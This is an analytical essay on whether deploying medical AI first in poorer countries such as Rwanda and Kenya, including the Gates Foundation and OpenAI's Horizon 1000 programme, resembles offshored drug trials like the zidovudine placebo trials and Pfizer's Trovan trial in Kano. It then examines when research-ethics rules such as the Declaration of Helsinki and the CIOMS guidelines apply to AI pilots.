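# The Ethics of Deploying Frontier Medical AI First Where Regulation Is Weakest

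## What medical AI is being deployed in poorer countries, and why there first?

Clinics in several poorer countries have begun to use artificial intelligence that advises health workers about their patients, reads medical images or answers patients' questions directly. Technology companies, foundations and governments are introducing these tools in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, while the technology is still new and sometimes before rich countries adopt it. Supporters argue that these countries are short of health workers and that delay would cause deaths. Critics compare the practice to companies moving drug trials to poorer countries.

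Most of the argument concerns tools that run on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to read and write free text, such as clinical notes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### What the tools do

A two-year-old with fever and a cough might be brought to a health post that has one nurse and no doctor. The nurse asks how long the child has been ill, takes a temperature, counts 48 breaths a minute and enters these findings in the clinic's electronic record, along with a diagnosis of malaria and a prescription. The software combines the note with its developer's standing instructions, often adds passages from national treatment guidelines, and sends the text over the internet to the model. The model returns a few sentences, for example that 48 breaths a minute is fast for a two-year-old and can mean pneumonia, and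 that the note records no malaria test. The nurse reads them and keeps or changes the plan.

The model's reply is based only on the note, so if the child's chest is drawing in with each breath and nobody typed that, the reply will not take it into account. The model also generates its reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far, so a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. A right answer helps only if the nurse has time to read it and the clinic has the antibiotic.

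Clinical decision support software gives a clinician advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Kim (2026), in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, describes a tool in Nairobi that checks clinicians' notes. Kenyan primary care depends heavily on clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients and prescribe without a doctor present, so the tool may provide the only check on a patient's treatment that day. A randomised trial of AI support in Kenyan primary care found no significant fall in treatment failure after 14 days, according to Pkhakadze (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*. A Rwandan company, eFiche, is planning an assistant for nurses with more functions. According to Grand Challenges' grant description, *AI-Enhanced Clinical Decision Support for Nurse-Led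 Health Posts in Rwanda*, it will be built into the company's existing record system, support diagnosis, suggest treatment plans, assess whether care follows the guidelines and identify possible adverse events.

Other tools advise patients directly, without a clinician. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), its announcement of the programme described below, notes that many people already use AI to manage their own care. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Bill Gates, who chairs the Gates Foundation, argued that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor" that would also summarise their conversations for the clinic when they went there (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*).

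AI that reads medical images is narrower and does not need an LLM. The software compares an image, such as a chest X-ray, with patterns learned from many labelled images and returns a score for the likelihood of disease. Peter Sands, who heads the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, told the same Davos session that the fund had put $170 million over four years into AI screening for tuberculosis. In Chad, the fund and the government set up mobile clinics to screen Sudanese refugees. There were no radiologists, and Sands saw no alternative to using software to interpret the results.

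Who can catch a mistake depends on the kind of tool. A nurse can overrule a bad suggestion, but a parent using a phone at home usually cannot recognise one. In the Chadian camps, no radiologist was there to check the software's readings. A laboratory test can still correct a false alarm, but a patient whom the software wrongly passes as healthy goes home without being tested.

### The shortage of health workers

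Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Nurses, clinical officers and community health workers do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, but they are scarce too. The region is short about 5.6 million health workers of all kinds according to OpenAI's announcement, and nearly 6 million according to Gates (2026), in *Expanding access to health care through AI*. Gates wrote that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, while the World Health Organization recommends about four, and that closing the gap at the current pace would take 180 years.

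There is some reason to doubt the 180-year figure. Cullinan reported from Davos the same week that Rwanda was two years into a four-year plan to quadruple its health workforce and already close to the target. The two claims are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the 180-year estimate extrapolates from the period before the plan, or perhaps the plan's tally includes people still in training. The discrepancy matters because the case for AI relies on the idea that hiring cannot meet the need. Gates said of developing countries that "you're never going to have enough doctors or clinicians" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Rwanda's plan suggests that a determined government with money can greatly increase its health workforce, at least for a few years.

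Gates cited a WHO estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in LMICs, a total that excludes people who never reach a clinic. Decision support could more plausibly reduce these deaths than those caused by a lack of care, since software can improve what a nurse does but cannot staff an empty health post.

Aid money is also getting scarcer. Adegoke (2026) notes in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the programme came roughly a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency, and while other Western governments were cutting their aid budgets. Donors wanted to achieve more with less money, but nobody had tested whether AI could make up the difference. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that AI efficiencies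 cannot replace the billions that governments have withdrawn.

### Horizon 1000

Horizon 1000 is the most prominent of the current programmes. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced it in January 2026. They committed $50 million and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, an average of $50,000 per clinic. The $50 million covers funding, technology and technical support, so some of it will be software and staff time rather than cash. The programme starts in Rwanda and is due to expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

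OpenAI describes tools that help frontline workers navigate complex guidelines and cut their paperwork. Gates says the tools will support health workers, not replace them, though he also expects AI in people's homes, where there may be no health worker. In Rwanda, the work was to start with tests in more than 50 clinics, according to AP's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics*.

The immediate doubts were mostly practical. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan data company Digital Umuganda, told AP that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda, the national language, would be a serious barrier to effective care. Adegoke pointed to unreliable electricity and internet, and to earlier technology projects that faded once the initial money ran out. Sands, an enthusiast, also said that many African primary care facilities have no internet connection and some have no power.

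After a visit in July 2026, Gates wrote in *Memories from an inspiring trip to Rwanda* that real pilots were under way and that Rwanda's National Health Intelligence Center in Kigali housed the programme. He didn't say how many clinics were involved or report any results, and he was still looking forward to the day when "we can point to a patient who got better healthcare because of it". In September, his introduction to the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026) discussed hypothetically what a phone could do for a community health worker.

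Meanwhile, funding grew much faster than the evidence. That same month, the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion for AI over two years, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). About 40% of that, or some $400 million, will go to health care, and it also has to pay for diagnostics, maternal care tools, and drug and vaccine discovery.

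### Why sponsors expect faster uptake in poorer countries

On a panel at Davos, Gates, Sands and Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information technology and innovation, had different reasons for thinking that poorer countries could overtake richer ones in medical AI, according to Devex's *Low resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health*.

Gates cited the scale of the need and the willingness of governments, which he described as embracing the technology and making sure that it moves "at full speed". By July he had turned the prediction into a moral claim. allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Butaro, in northern Rwanda, that if AI takes its normal course it will stay in rich countries, where the customers and the data centres are, and that this would be "a great injustice". The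 usual complaint is that it is unfair for poorer countries to go first, whereas Gates thinks it is unfair for them to go last.

Sands gave two reasons. He expects little resistance from people who fear for their work, because a tool that reads X-rays threatens no one's job where there are no radiologists. He also believes, according to Cullinan, that LMICs could adopt the tools faster than developed economies, which are more regulated. Cullinan paraphrases this second reason and quotes Sands directly only on jobs, so the exact phrasing of the second reason deserves little weight.

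According to Ingabire, Rwanda's government has extended internet access to around 97% of the population and now plans decision support for its more than 60,000 community health workers. About 70% of the cases they handle are malaria, so the government's priorities include better malaria diagnosis and forecasts of where cases will appear and which medicines will run short. She also wants models that learn from Rwanda's own data and fit local conditions, and she mentioned talks with the AI company Anthropic about a national health data platform. In her account, Rwanda is a customer with its own requirements, some of which, such as the malaria forecasts, have little to do with chatbots.

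### Need, invitation and thin regulation

These statements contain three different motives for going to a poorer country first, and the ethical case depends heavily on which one drives the decision.

Gates cites need most often as the motive, and the workforce figures support it. Need explains why a good tool might save more lives in Rwanda than in Denmark, but not why Rwanda in particular, since by Gates's account the country has cut deaths among children under five by 73% since 2000. A sponsor who followed need alone would probably start somewhere with fewer nurses and higher mortality, but the lack of electricity in clinics there would be an obstacle. Overloaded nurses stand to gain the most from good suggestions, but they also have the least time to spot bad ones.

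The government's invitation better explains the choice of Rwanda. In April 2025 Ingabire signed an agreement with the Gates Foundation for a Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, for which the foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). Andrew Muhire, a senior official in the health ministry, told AP that Horizon 1000 was a "transformative opportunity". This largely rebuts the charge that outsiders imposed the tools, though less so for patients, who were not party to the agreement. The government also receives the money at a time when other donors are leaving, which may make it hard for it to insist on conditions.

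Critics worry that weak regulation is a motive for deploying in these countries first. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Gates's launch essay lists it as a reason, though a sponsor would be unlikely to admit it. Sands's remark comes closest, but it was a forecast about speed, and the organisation he heads is not one of the two funders. A commentator for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, heard no good solutions to AI governance at Davos and judged that even well-meaning companies have strong incentives to move to less regulated countries. That remark was about AI companies in general, so for Horizon 1000 it is evidence only of an incentive. Whether Rwandan or Kenyan oversight is in fact weaker depends on what each regulator has the power to do.

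The three motives are hard for an outsider to tell apart because sponsors could choose the same clinic for any of them. A change in the rules would make the difference easier to see. If Rwanda began to require a completed trial and a licence before any LLM could advise a nurse, a sponsor who had come because of need, or because the government asked, would have reason to stay and comply, while one who had come to deploy quickly would start looking at other countries.

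### Testing, routine deployment and data collection

What a sponsor moves abroad also matters. Drug companies usually moved the trial, testing a product in one country and selling it mainly in others. An AI sponsor can move at least three things, and a single programme can move all of them.

Testing whether a tool works can put patients at very little risk. PATH, a global health non-profit, describes a "silent" trial in Rwanda in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*. PATH and its partners put health questions to models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude in Kinyarwanda and other African languages. The community health workers never see the answers, so the models cannot influence anyone's care. Researchers learn more from a trial in which clinicians do see the answers, but patients face more risk.

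Routine deployment means using a tool in ordinary care because someone has already judged it good enough. Horizon 1000 falls between research and routine deployment. OpenAI calls it a pilot, AP wrote that Rwanda would test the technology, and Gates wrote of African leaders who "pioneer the deployment" of AI in health. Capital FM, a Nairobi broadcaster, reported that officials saw Rwanda as an ideal testing ground for governance models. The choice of word matters because research on people normally needs approval from an independent ethics committee before it starts, while a change to a clinic's routine often gets a lighter review or none.

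A tool that runs inside the medical record can gather notes, diagnoses and corrections from every consultation, and developers can use this material to improve the next model. Ordinary drug trials have no close parallel to this. Rwanda has good reasons to want the data collected. The Gates Foundation estimates that more than 90% of the data behind early LLMs came from English-language sources, and a model trained on little Kinyarwanda will serve Rwandans badly. eFiche plans to train its model on past health records. According to Rwanda's Ministry of Health in *New Health Intelligence Center to drive real-time, evidence-based decisions* (2025), the center pools data from village health workers up to the national referral hospitals. But the same records could be valuable to a foreign company, and OpenAI's announcement contains no terms on who may use the data from the clinics or for what. The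 lack of terms isn't evidence of misuse, but it leaves unclear what Rwanda gives in exchange for the tools.

### The question

An offshored trial is a clinical trial that a sponsor from a rich country runs in a poorer one, partly because it is cheaper, faster or less restricted there. In the cases that gave the practice its bad name, patients carried the risk of an unproven drug and often lost access to it when the trial ended, while the benefits went mainly to people elsewhere. The AI deployments resemble these trials in that they involve a foreign sponsor, an unproven product, patients with few alternatives, and regulators who may lack the means to check the product. They also differ in important ways, because the host government has asked for the tools, the sponsors say that local patients are the intended users, and the clinician can ignore the advice. Whether those differences are enough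 to avoid the same problems depends on who bears the harm when a tool is wrong, whether anyone is measuring that harm, and whether the clinics can still get and pay for the tool after the sponsors' money runs out.

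## What went wrong in offshored drug trials?

Companies moved drug trials to poorer countries mainly to save time and money. A trial cannot finish until it has enough patients. Shah wrote in *Nigeria charges Pfizer for unethical Trovan trial* that 80% of trials in the West missed their recruitment deadlines and that major companies were running half or more of their trials outside their main markets. A crowded public hospital can often fill a trial quickly, and its doctors and beds cost less. Many of its patients have also never taken a drug for their condition, so earlier treatment does not affect the results.

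Lighter rules also attracted sponsors. Angell (1997), in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, observed that research in poorer countries became more attractive as regulations at home tightened, and that sponsors ran many studies there that they could not have run at home. For example, AstraZeneca ran placebo trials of its antipsychotic Seroquel almost exclusively in low- and middle-income countries because of strict laws in the EU and the US, according to van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff (2026), in *Accounting for EU external effects*. Critics call this ethics dumping, which means exporting research practices because people at home would not accept them.

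These motives explain some trials better than others. Critics often cite the four cases below, but a drug company ran only the one in Nigeria. Public agencies, research institutes and a non-profit ran the others, in Thailand, Africa and India, to find cheap ways to protect people in the host countries.

### Zidovudine and the placebo dispute

In 1994 researchers in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine, also called AZT, cuts the risk of a pregnant woman passing HIV to her baby by two thirds. Under the treatment, which doctors called the 076 regimen after the trial's number, a woman took the drug five times a day from some point between the 14th and 34th weeks of pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour. Her baby then took it for six weeks. The regimen became standard care in the US the same year, but it cost about $800, and most developing countries could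 neither afford nor deliver it.

Researchers therefore looked for a shorter and cheaper course of treatment. The US government funded at least nine trials in sub-Saharan Africa and Thailand, other governments funded five, and the UN's AIDS programme funded one, according to *Clinical trials in developing countries* (1998). All but one of the disputed trials gave the comparison group a placebo.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 1997. They argued that because an effective treatment already existed, researchers should run equivalence trials, giving every woman an effective drug and testing whether a short course worked as well as the long one. They did not accept that local practice excused the placebo, because women in these countries went untreated due to the drug's price,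 not because doctors had judged that no treatment was best for them.

Angell, then the journal's executive editor, supported them in the same issue. In her view, researchers may compare two treatments only if they are in equipoise, meaning they have no good reason to think one is better. At the time, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, entitled every participant, including those in the control group, to the "best proven diagnostic and therapeutic method". Angell thought that basing the standard of care, the treatment a trial's comparison group receives, on local practice would let sponsors exploit people simply because they were poor. She compared the trials with the Tuskegee study, whose defenders had also said that the participants would have gone untreated anyway. In that study, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor Black men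 with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available.

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the two US agencies sponsoring much of the research, replied in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997) that the Tuskegee comparison was unfair. They wrote that nobody had shown the 076 regimen worked in developing countries, and that those countries could not afford it. A placebo group, they argued, would show definitively whether the treatment was safe and effective in the places where doctors would use it. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Tuskegee Redux?*, they also argued that the long regimen needed more medical monitoring than these countries could provide, and that using placebos would produce an answer sooner and so spare more infants.

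The first results came from Bangkok, where the Thai health ministry, Mahidol University and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had enrolled 397 women at two hospitals with their written consent. Half took a short course of zidovudine, which cost $50, twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour. The other half took a placebo. All of the women received infant formula, because breastfeeding can also transmit HIV. According to CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*, the risk of transmission was 9.2% with the drug and 18.6% with the placebo, a reduction of 51%.

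These figures support the sponsors on method. The short course achieved less than the 66% reduction of the long one, so an equivalence trial might have shown only that it was worse. Health ministries that could never afford the long course would still not have known whether the short one was better than nothing. Comparing the treated women with earlier patients was risky too. The transmission rate among untreated women in the same hospitals had been 24.2% a few years before, and nobody knew why it had since fallen to 18.6%. If everyone had received a useless drug, it would have seemed to prevent almost a quarter of infections compared with the old rate. The real drug would have seemed to prevent 62%, which exaggerates the effect but supports the right conclusion. The researchers couldn't have known that in advance.

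The placebo group also had more infected infants, with 35 testing positive for HIV by the time CDC reported, against 17 in the treated group. If the 076 regimen had worked as well in Bangkok as in its original trial, it would have prevented about 23 of those 35 infections. Better information does not answer Angell's objection, because she held that the goals of research always come second to the well-being of the participants. The main disagreement is over whether researchers owe participants more than the local clinic would have given them, which no trial result can settle.

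The comparison with Tuskegee went too far. The Tuskegee researchers deceived the men and kept the study going after an effective treatment had become widely available. The women in the Bangkok trial consented in writing. Once the Thai results were in, researchers stopped enrolling women in the placebo group of a sister trial in Côte d'Ivoire and offered the drug to everyone in the study. Some AIDS activists also sided with the sponsors. Treatment Action Group, a New York campaign group, argued in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* that without a placebo group, researchers might never have learned that the short course worked, or whether it was doing more harm than good.

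How much the treatment helped after the trials depended on money and on how mothers fed their babies. The New York Review of Books noted that Thailand could afford the short course of zidovudine, while African countries would find it harder to pay for and could only hope for aid. *Short course zidovudine cuts vertical transmission of HIV* (Kmietowicz, 1999) reported that the short course reduced transmission by only a third among women who breastfed, as most did in Côte d'Ivoire.

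### Pfizer in Kano

The zidovudine researchers had consent and ethics approval, and the dispute was over the design of their trials. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, the consent and approval were in doubt.

In 1996 the worst meningitis epidemic in Nigeria's history killed almost 12,000 people in six months. During the epidemic, Pfizer researchers tested trovafloxacin (Trovan), an antibiotic the company was developing, at Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. They enrolled about 200 children, giving half of them Trovan and half ceftriaxone, an established antibiotic. Doctors Without Borders was already treating patients with approved antibiotics at the same hospital. Five children who received Trovan died, as did six who received ceftriaxone.

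A panel of Nigerian medical experts investigated Pfizer's 1996 drug trial in Nigeria, but its report stayed secret for five years until the *Washington Post* obtained a copy. According to the *Post*'s story, carried by Deseret News as *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, the panel concluded that Pfizer had run "an illegal trial of an unregistered drug". It found no record that anyone had told the children or their parents that they were part of an experiment. It also noted that Pfizer's doctors finished their trial and left while the epidemic was still raging. The drug's expected market was the US, with forecast sales of up to $1 billion a year.

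The worst finding concerned the ethics approval. When a company uses a foreign trial to seek approval for a drug, US rules require it to show that an ethics committee reviewed the research beforehand. Pfizer had sent the US regulator an approval letter from a Nigerian hospital that had no ethics committee at the time. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Kano doctor Pfizer named as principal investigator, admitted writing the letter after the experiment and backdating it to a week before the start. The panel judged that Pfizer's American staff had controlled the trial and that Dutse had led it "only by name". Pfizer accepted that the letter was "incorrect" but said it had believed at the time that its researchers were following the proper procedure.

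Pfizer contested almost everything else. *Trovan, Kano State Civil Case*, its 2007 summary of its defence, quotes a March 1996 letter from Nigeria's drug regulator saying that investigators could legally use the drug, but the regulator's former director told the panel that the agency had been unaware of the experiment. Pfizer also argued that Nigerian law did not require an ethics committee's approval, but even if so, that did not excuse a backdated letter.

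Pfizer said that local nurses had explained the trial to parents in Hausa, the main local language, and that the parents had consented orally. Oral consent can be reasonable where many parents cannot read, but it left no signed record, and some families later said that nobody had told them about the trial. Pfizer's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2009), which asked the US Supreme Court to stop the families' lawsuits, described their allegation that staff never explained that some children would get the new drug and others an established one.

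Critics have often overstated the deaths. BBC News' *Pfizer*, for instance, reported that 11 children died after the company gave them the experimental drug, but six of them had received ceftriaxone instead. SOMO, a Dutch group that campaigns on corporate conduct, conceded in *Pfizer should make ethics a priority* that nobody had proved a direct link between the trial and the deaths or disabilities. Meningitis itself kills and disables many children.

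Pfizer overstated its case too. It claimed the trial proved that Trovan had helped to save lives, citing a 94.4% survival rate. But ABA Journal's *Pfizer Defends Nigerian Drug Tests* reported that 93.8% of the children on ceftriaxone survived, so the trial gave no sign that Trovan was better. Pfizer also cited a 90% survival rate in the rest of the hospital, but nobody had randomly assigned patients to the trial or the other wards, so the groups may have differed from the start.

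The families' lawyers also objected to the dosing of the comparison drug, ceftriaxone. Pfizer's staff cut later doses to a third of the first, which the company said was to reduce the pain of the injections. A low dose can make a rival drug look worse than it is. Pfizer replied that the reduced dose was still about 620 times the level needed to kill the bacteria, and that a later study sponsored by Doctors Without Borders had found a smaller total dose effective. This is a fairly good reply, but another complaint is harder to answer. A ten-year-old girl, identified only as Patient 0069, received Trovan for three days while her condition deteriorated, and she died without receiving any other antibiotic.

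Compensation took well over a decade. Pfizer settled with the Kano state government in 2009, denying any wrongdoing, and announced a fund of up to $35 million for participants, $30 million for local health projects and $10 million for the state's legal costs (Pfizer, 2009). The first four families received $175,000 each in 2011, 15 years after the trial, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Nigeria* (2014) recorded the final payments in November 2014. Claimants had to prove their identity with DNA tests, which a Pfizer spokesperson told the BMJ ensured that the money reached the right people. Some families dropped out because they feared another secret experiment.

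US courts never ruled on whether Pfizer had wronged the children. A federal appeals court did hold in 2009 that customary international law forbids medical experiments on people who have not consented, and the families then settled, according to *Settlement in Abdullahi v. Pfizer* from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

Trovan was of little use to Nigerian children. The US regulator never approved it for treating children in America, and severely restricted its use in adults in 1999 after reports of liver damage and deaths. The trial also did wider damage to trust. In 2003 residents of Kano boycotted a polio vaccination campaign because of rumours that it was a Western plot to make Africans infertile, and polio eventually spread from Nigeria to 25 countries that had been free of it. Taipei Times (2007) reported that people cited the Pfizer trial as one reason for their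 suspicion, though it is impossible to say how much of the boycott the trial explains.

### Unscreened women in India

Cervical cancer usually develops slowly, and screening can find early changes while they are still treatable. Rich countries had long used the Pap smear, a laboratory test of cells from the cervix. India had too few facilities to offer it nationwide, so researchers wanted a test that a trained health worker could do without a laboratory. The main candidate was visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA), in which the health worker applies vinegar to the cervix and looks for patches that turn white.

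From 1998, researchers ran three large trials of cervical cancer screening in India, in Mumbai and the rural districts of Osmanabad and Dindigul. The backers included the US National Institutes of Health, the International Agency for Research on Cancer and the Gates Foundation. In these cluster-randomised trials, researchers assigned whole neighbourhoods or villages at random to be offered screening or not. Suba (2014), in *US-funded measurements of cervical cancer death rates in India*, counted 224,929 women who were offered screening and 138,624 who were not. At least 254 of the unscreened women died of cervical cancer.

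Suba, an American pathologist who had run a screening programme in Vietnam, thought researchers had let women die to establish what doctors already knew. Srinivasan (2013) argued in *Ethics of 'standard care' in randomised controlled trials of screening* that three proven screening methods existed (the Pap smear, visual inspection with acetic acid, and a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer) and that withholding all of them breached both the Declaration of Helsinki and India's guidelines.

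The researchers answered that India had no national screening programme and needed strong evidence before paying for one. Women in the control group received health education and could get screened elsewhere. Srinivasan (2016), in *Have scientists met their ethical responsibility towards research participants?*, replied that being free to get screened is not the same as being screened, which is plainly true for poor women with no clinic offering it. She added that Western countries had adopted the Pap smear and confirmed its effect without randomised trials.

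The results partly support each side. In Osmanabad the researchers compared no screening with three tests, each offered once. The unscreened group had 64 deaths, and Open's *Three groundbreaking clinical trials on cervical cancer raise uncomfortable questions* reports 34 in the virus test group, 54 in the Pap smear group and 56 in the VIA group. The groups were roughly similar in size, so a single Pap smear, the method with the best record in rich countries, achieved little in rural India. The critics had underestimated how much a test's success depends on where it is used. But in Mumbai, where health workers repeated VIA over several rounds, it cut deaths by 31%, and the Center for Genetics and Society carried a report that the method could save 22,000 lives a year in India.

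Screening would not have prevented all 254 deaths. If it cuts deaths by 31%, it would have prevented about 30 of the 98 deaths in Mumbai's unscreened group. In Osmanabad, the virus test would have prevented perhaps another 30. That is still a lot of deaths, but critics quote a total several times larger than the number they can fairly attribute to the lack of screening.

Suba's best argument, quoted in Open's *Ethics on trial*, was that all three trials should have closed their unscreened groups once researchers in Dindigul, Tamil Nadu, had shown by 2007 that one round of VIA reduced deaths. Mumbai and Osmanabad kept theirs. The investigators could argue that a result from one district might not hold in another, but by then they had much less reason to doubt VIA than in 1998. Sankaranarayanan, Nene and colleagues (2014), in *Response to article titled "US-funded measurements of cervical cancer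 death rates"*, accused Suba of distorting the facts and pointed out that they had later offered screening to the control women.

Consent was a separate problem. Suba reported that the American office that oversees research on people had found that the researchers gave the women too little information. But Chakravarthi (2025) describes a Mumbai trial with more oversight than the word "dumping" suggests. The hospital's ethics committees approved it, a board of international experts reviewed it every year, and a social worker counselled women in the screening group before they consented by signature or thumbprint.

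Some ethicists reject the case against the trials. Lie (2018), in *The cervical cancer screening trials in India*, noted that a project funded by the European Commission had made them a standard example of unethical research, and found it remarkable that people attacked, in the name of ethics, work that could improve women's health. A group of cancer researchers defended such designs where the host community has a reasonable chance of adopting the method. The critics' answer is the title of a paper by Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016), *Researchers' First Duty Is to the Participants*. The same disagreement arose over zidovudine, though there the harm appeared sooner.

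### A vaccine project that was not called a trial

In 2009 the non-profit PATH began vaccinating girls aged 10 to 14 in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. PATH later ran the silent test of AI models in Rwanda and sponsored the randomised trial of AI support in Kenya. For the Indian project, PATH worked with the Indian Council of Medical Research and the two state governments, the manufacturers donated the doses, and the Gates Foundation paid for the work. India had already licensed the vaccines, and PATH called this a demonstration project because the aim was to learn how to deliver them, not to test whether they worked.

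More than 23,000 girls had taken part by April 2010, when the Indian government suspended the project after health activists publicised the deaths of seven girls. Official investigators concluded that the vaccine was unlikely to have caused the deaths, which included a drowning and a snakebite.

The Indian parliament's standing committee on health was much harsher when it reported in August 2013. It concluded that the project was a clinical trial and that PATH had avoided the rules for trials by calling it something else. In Andhra Pradesh, hostel wardens and head teachers had signed many of the consent forms in place of parents. The committee also criticised the arrangements for recording serious side effects. It accused PATH of promoting the manufacturers' commercial interests and blamed the Indian research council and the national drug regulator for letting the project go ahead.

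PATH rejected the findings. A spokesperson told the BMJ that PATH had followed the guidance of India's highest medical research authority, two state governments and three ethics committees, and that the design reflected the country's regulatory standards at the time. The spokesperson also cited the need for a vaccine, since cervical cancer killed nearly 73,000 Indian women a year, more than died in pregnancy and childbirth.

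The approvals are a good defence against the charge that PATH bypassed Indian institutions, but they do little to answer the criticism over consent, because a warden's signature is not evidence of what a girl's parents knew or wanted. The commercial accusation is the weakest of the committee's claims. A company that donates vaccine may well hope for a later contract, but that does not show that PATH shared the hope, and the disease was common enough on its own to justify a delivery study.

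It is harder to judge whether the project was a trial. The vaccine was not experimental, but PATH was collecting information from girls who would not otherwise have been vaccinated, to learn how a new programme worked. As with an AI "pilot", the safeguards that applied depended on what the project was called.

### A checklist of failures

The word "exploitation" covers several separate failures in these cases, and a sponsor can avoid one while committing another.

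| Failure | Zidovudine trials | Kano | Cervical screening | HPV vaccine project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group denied proven care | Yes | Disputed: lowered dose of a proven drug | Yes, though the sides dispute how well proven | No comparison group |
| Defective consent | Not in Bangkok | Yes | Yes, according to a US regulator | Yes, in Andhra Pradesh |
| Weak or bypassed local review | Not in Bangkok | Yes | Committee approved the design | Committees approved it, but not as a trial |
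| No compensation for injury | Not a main complaint | None for 15 years | Suba called for payments | No proven injury |
| No access afterwards | Harder in Africa than in Thailand | Yes, but the drug proved unsafe | Partly: researchers later screened controls | No national programme for at least a decade |
| Benefits mainly to patients elsewhere | No | Yes, by the panel's account | No | Alleged, on weak evidence |

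Local review protects patients less than it appears to. Of these cases, only the Kano trial ran without an ethics committee. In Bangkok and Mumbai, committees reviewed and approved the designs that critics condemned, presumably because they accepted local practice as the standard of care. Angell had warned that such committees vary widely in how well they protect patients when researchers' interests conflict with patients' interests.

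Kano is also the only case that clearly fits the popular picture of patients in a poor country testing a product for a rich one. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues cite the Indian screening trials as ethics dumping, and they are right in that American researchers could hardly have left a control group unscreened at home. But the researchers were testing a method for India that rich countries with laboratories had little reason to use. Critics who treat every offshored trial as extraction miss that the researchers in Bangkok and Mumbai meant to help local patients, and that their good intentions did not prevent the harm to the control groups.

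Some critics have also called the offer to join such trials coercive, arguing that a person with no other treatment cannot refuse. *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) rejects this charge. That seems right, since a trial adds an option without taking any away. The better complaint is that the sponsor takes advantage of the person's limited options. To address this, *Ethical Issues in Clinical Trials* proposes guaranteeing participants' future care. This is a form of post-trial access, the continued provision of a treatment to those who helped test it.

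In a later letter that Public Citizen published, the critics of the zidovudine trials themselves wrote that the failure of local and sponsoring governments to introduce short courses five years earlier had caused more avoidable infections among infants than differences in trial design had.

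## When do research ethics rules apply to a medical AI tool?

A clinic can usually switch on a new AI tool for every patient without asking an ethics committee. If it switches the tool on for half of its clinicians, compares the results and publishes them, it normally needs a committee's approval first, and it may need the patients' consent too. The tool puts a patient at the same risk either way, but research ethics rules cover research, while clinics may change ordinary care on their own judgement, within the limits of medical and device law.

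Whether research ethics rules apply depends on the purpose of the activity. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), published by CIOMS, a council that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded, define research as activities "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable health knowledge". Researchers want to learn something that holds beyond the people they study, while a clinician who tries a different dose wants to help one patient.

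In a quality improvement study, a clinic evaluates a change to its own routine care, such as a new reminder to weigh children. Committees often review these studies more lightly than trials. "Pilot" and "demonstration project" have no fixed meaning in the rules, which left room for PATH and the Indian parliament's committee to disagree over the HPV vaccine project.

AI makes it harder to separate treatment from research, because software inside the medical record can log every consultation and compare clinicians at almost no extra cost. A clinic can therefore treat and study its patients at the same time. Ethicists call a health system that does this routinely a learning healthcare system, and CIOMS left such systems outside the scope of its guidelines.

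### What the standards require

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the latest version of the code that critics of the zidovudine trials invoked. It covers medical research on people, including research on their identifiable data. Neither the Declaration nor the CIOMS guidelines are law, but governments write them into national rules, and many funders and journals require researchers to follow them.

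The Declaration of Helsinki and the CIOMS guidelines both require an ethics committee's approval. Under the Declaration, an international study needs approval in both the sponsor's country and the host country. CIOMS holds that standards in poor settings should be no less strict than in rich ones. Where committees are missing or untrained, it expects sponsors to help establish them, without making funding depend on a decision about any particular study.

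Researchers must also explain the study to each participant, including its risks, its funding and any conflicts of interest, and normally obtain a signature. Under the CIOMS guidelines, permission from a community leader or other authority never replaces the individual's consent, so a health minister's invitation cannot replace the consent of patients. A committee can waive consent if the study would be impractical without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. It should first consider whether a simpler form of consent would work.

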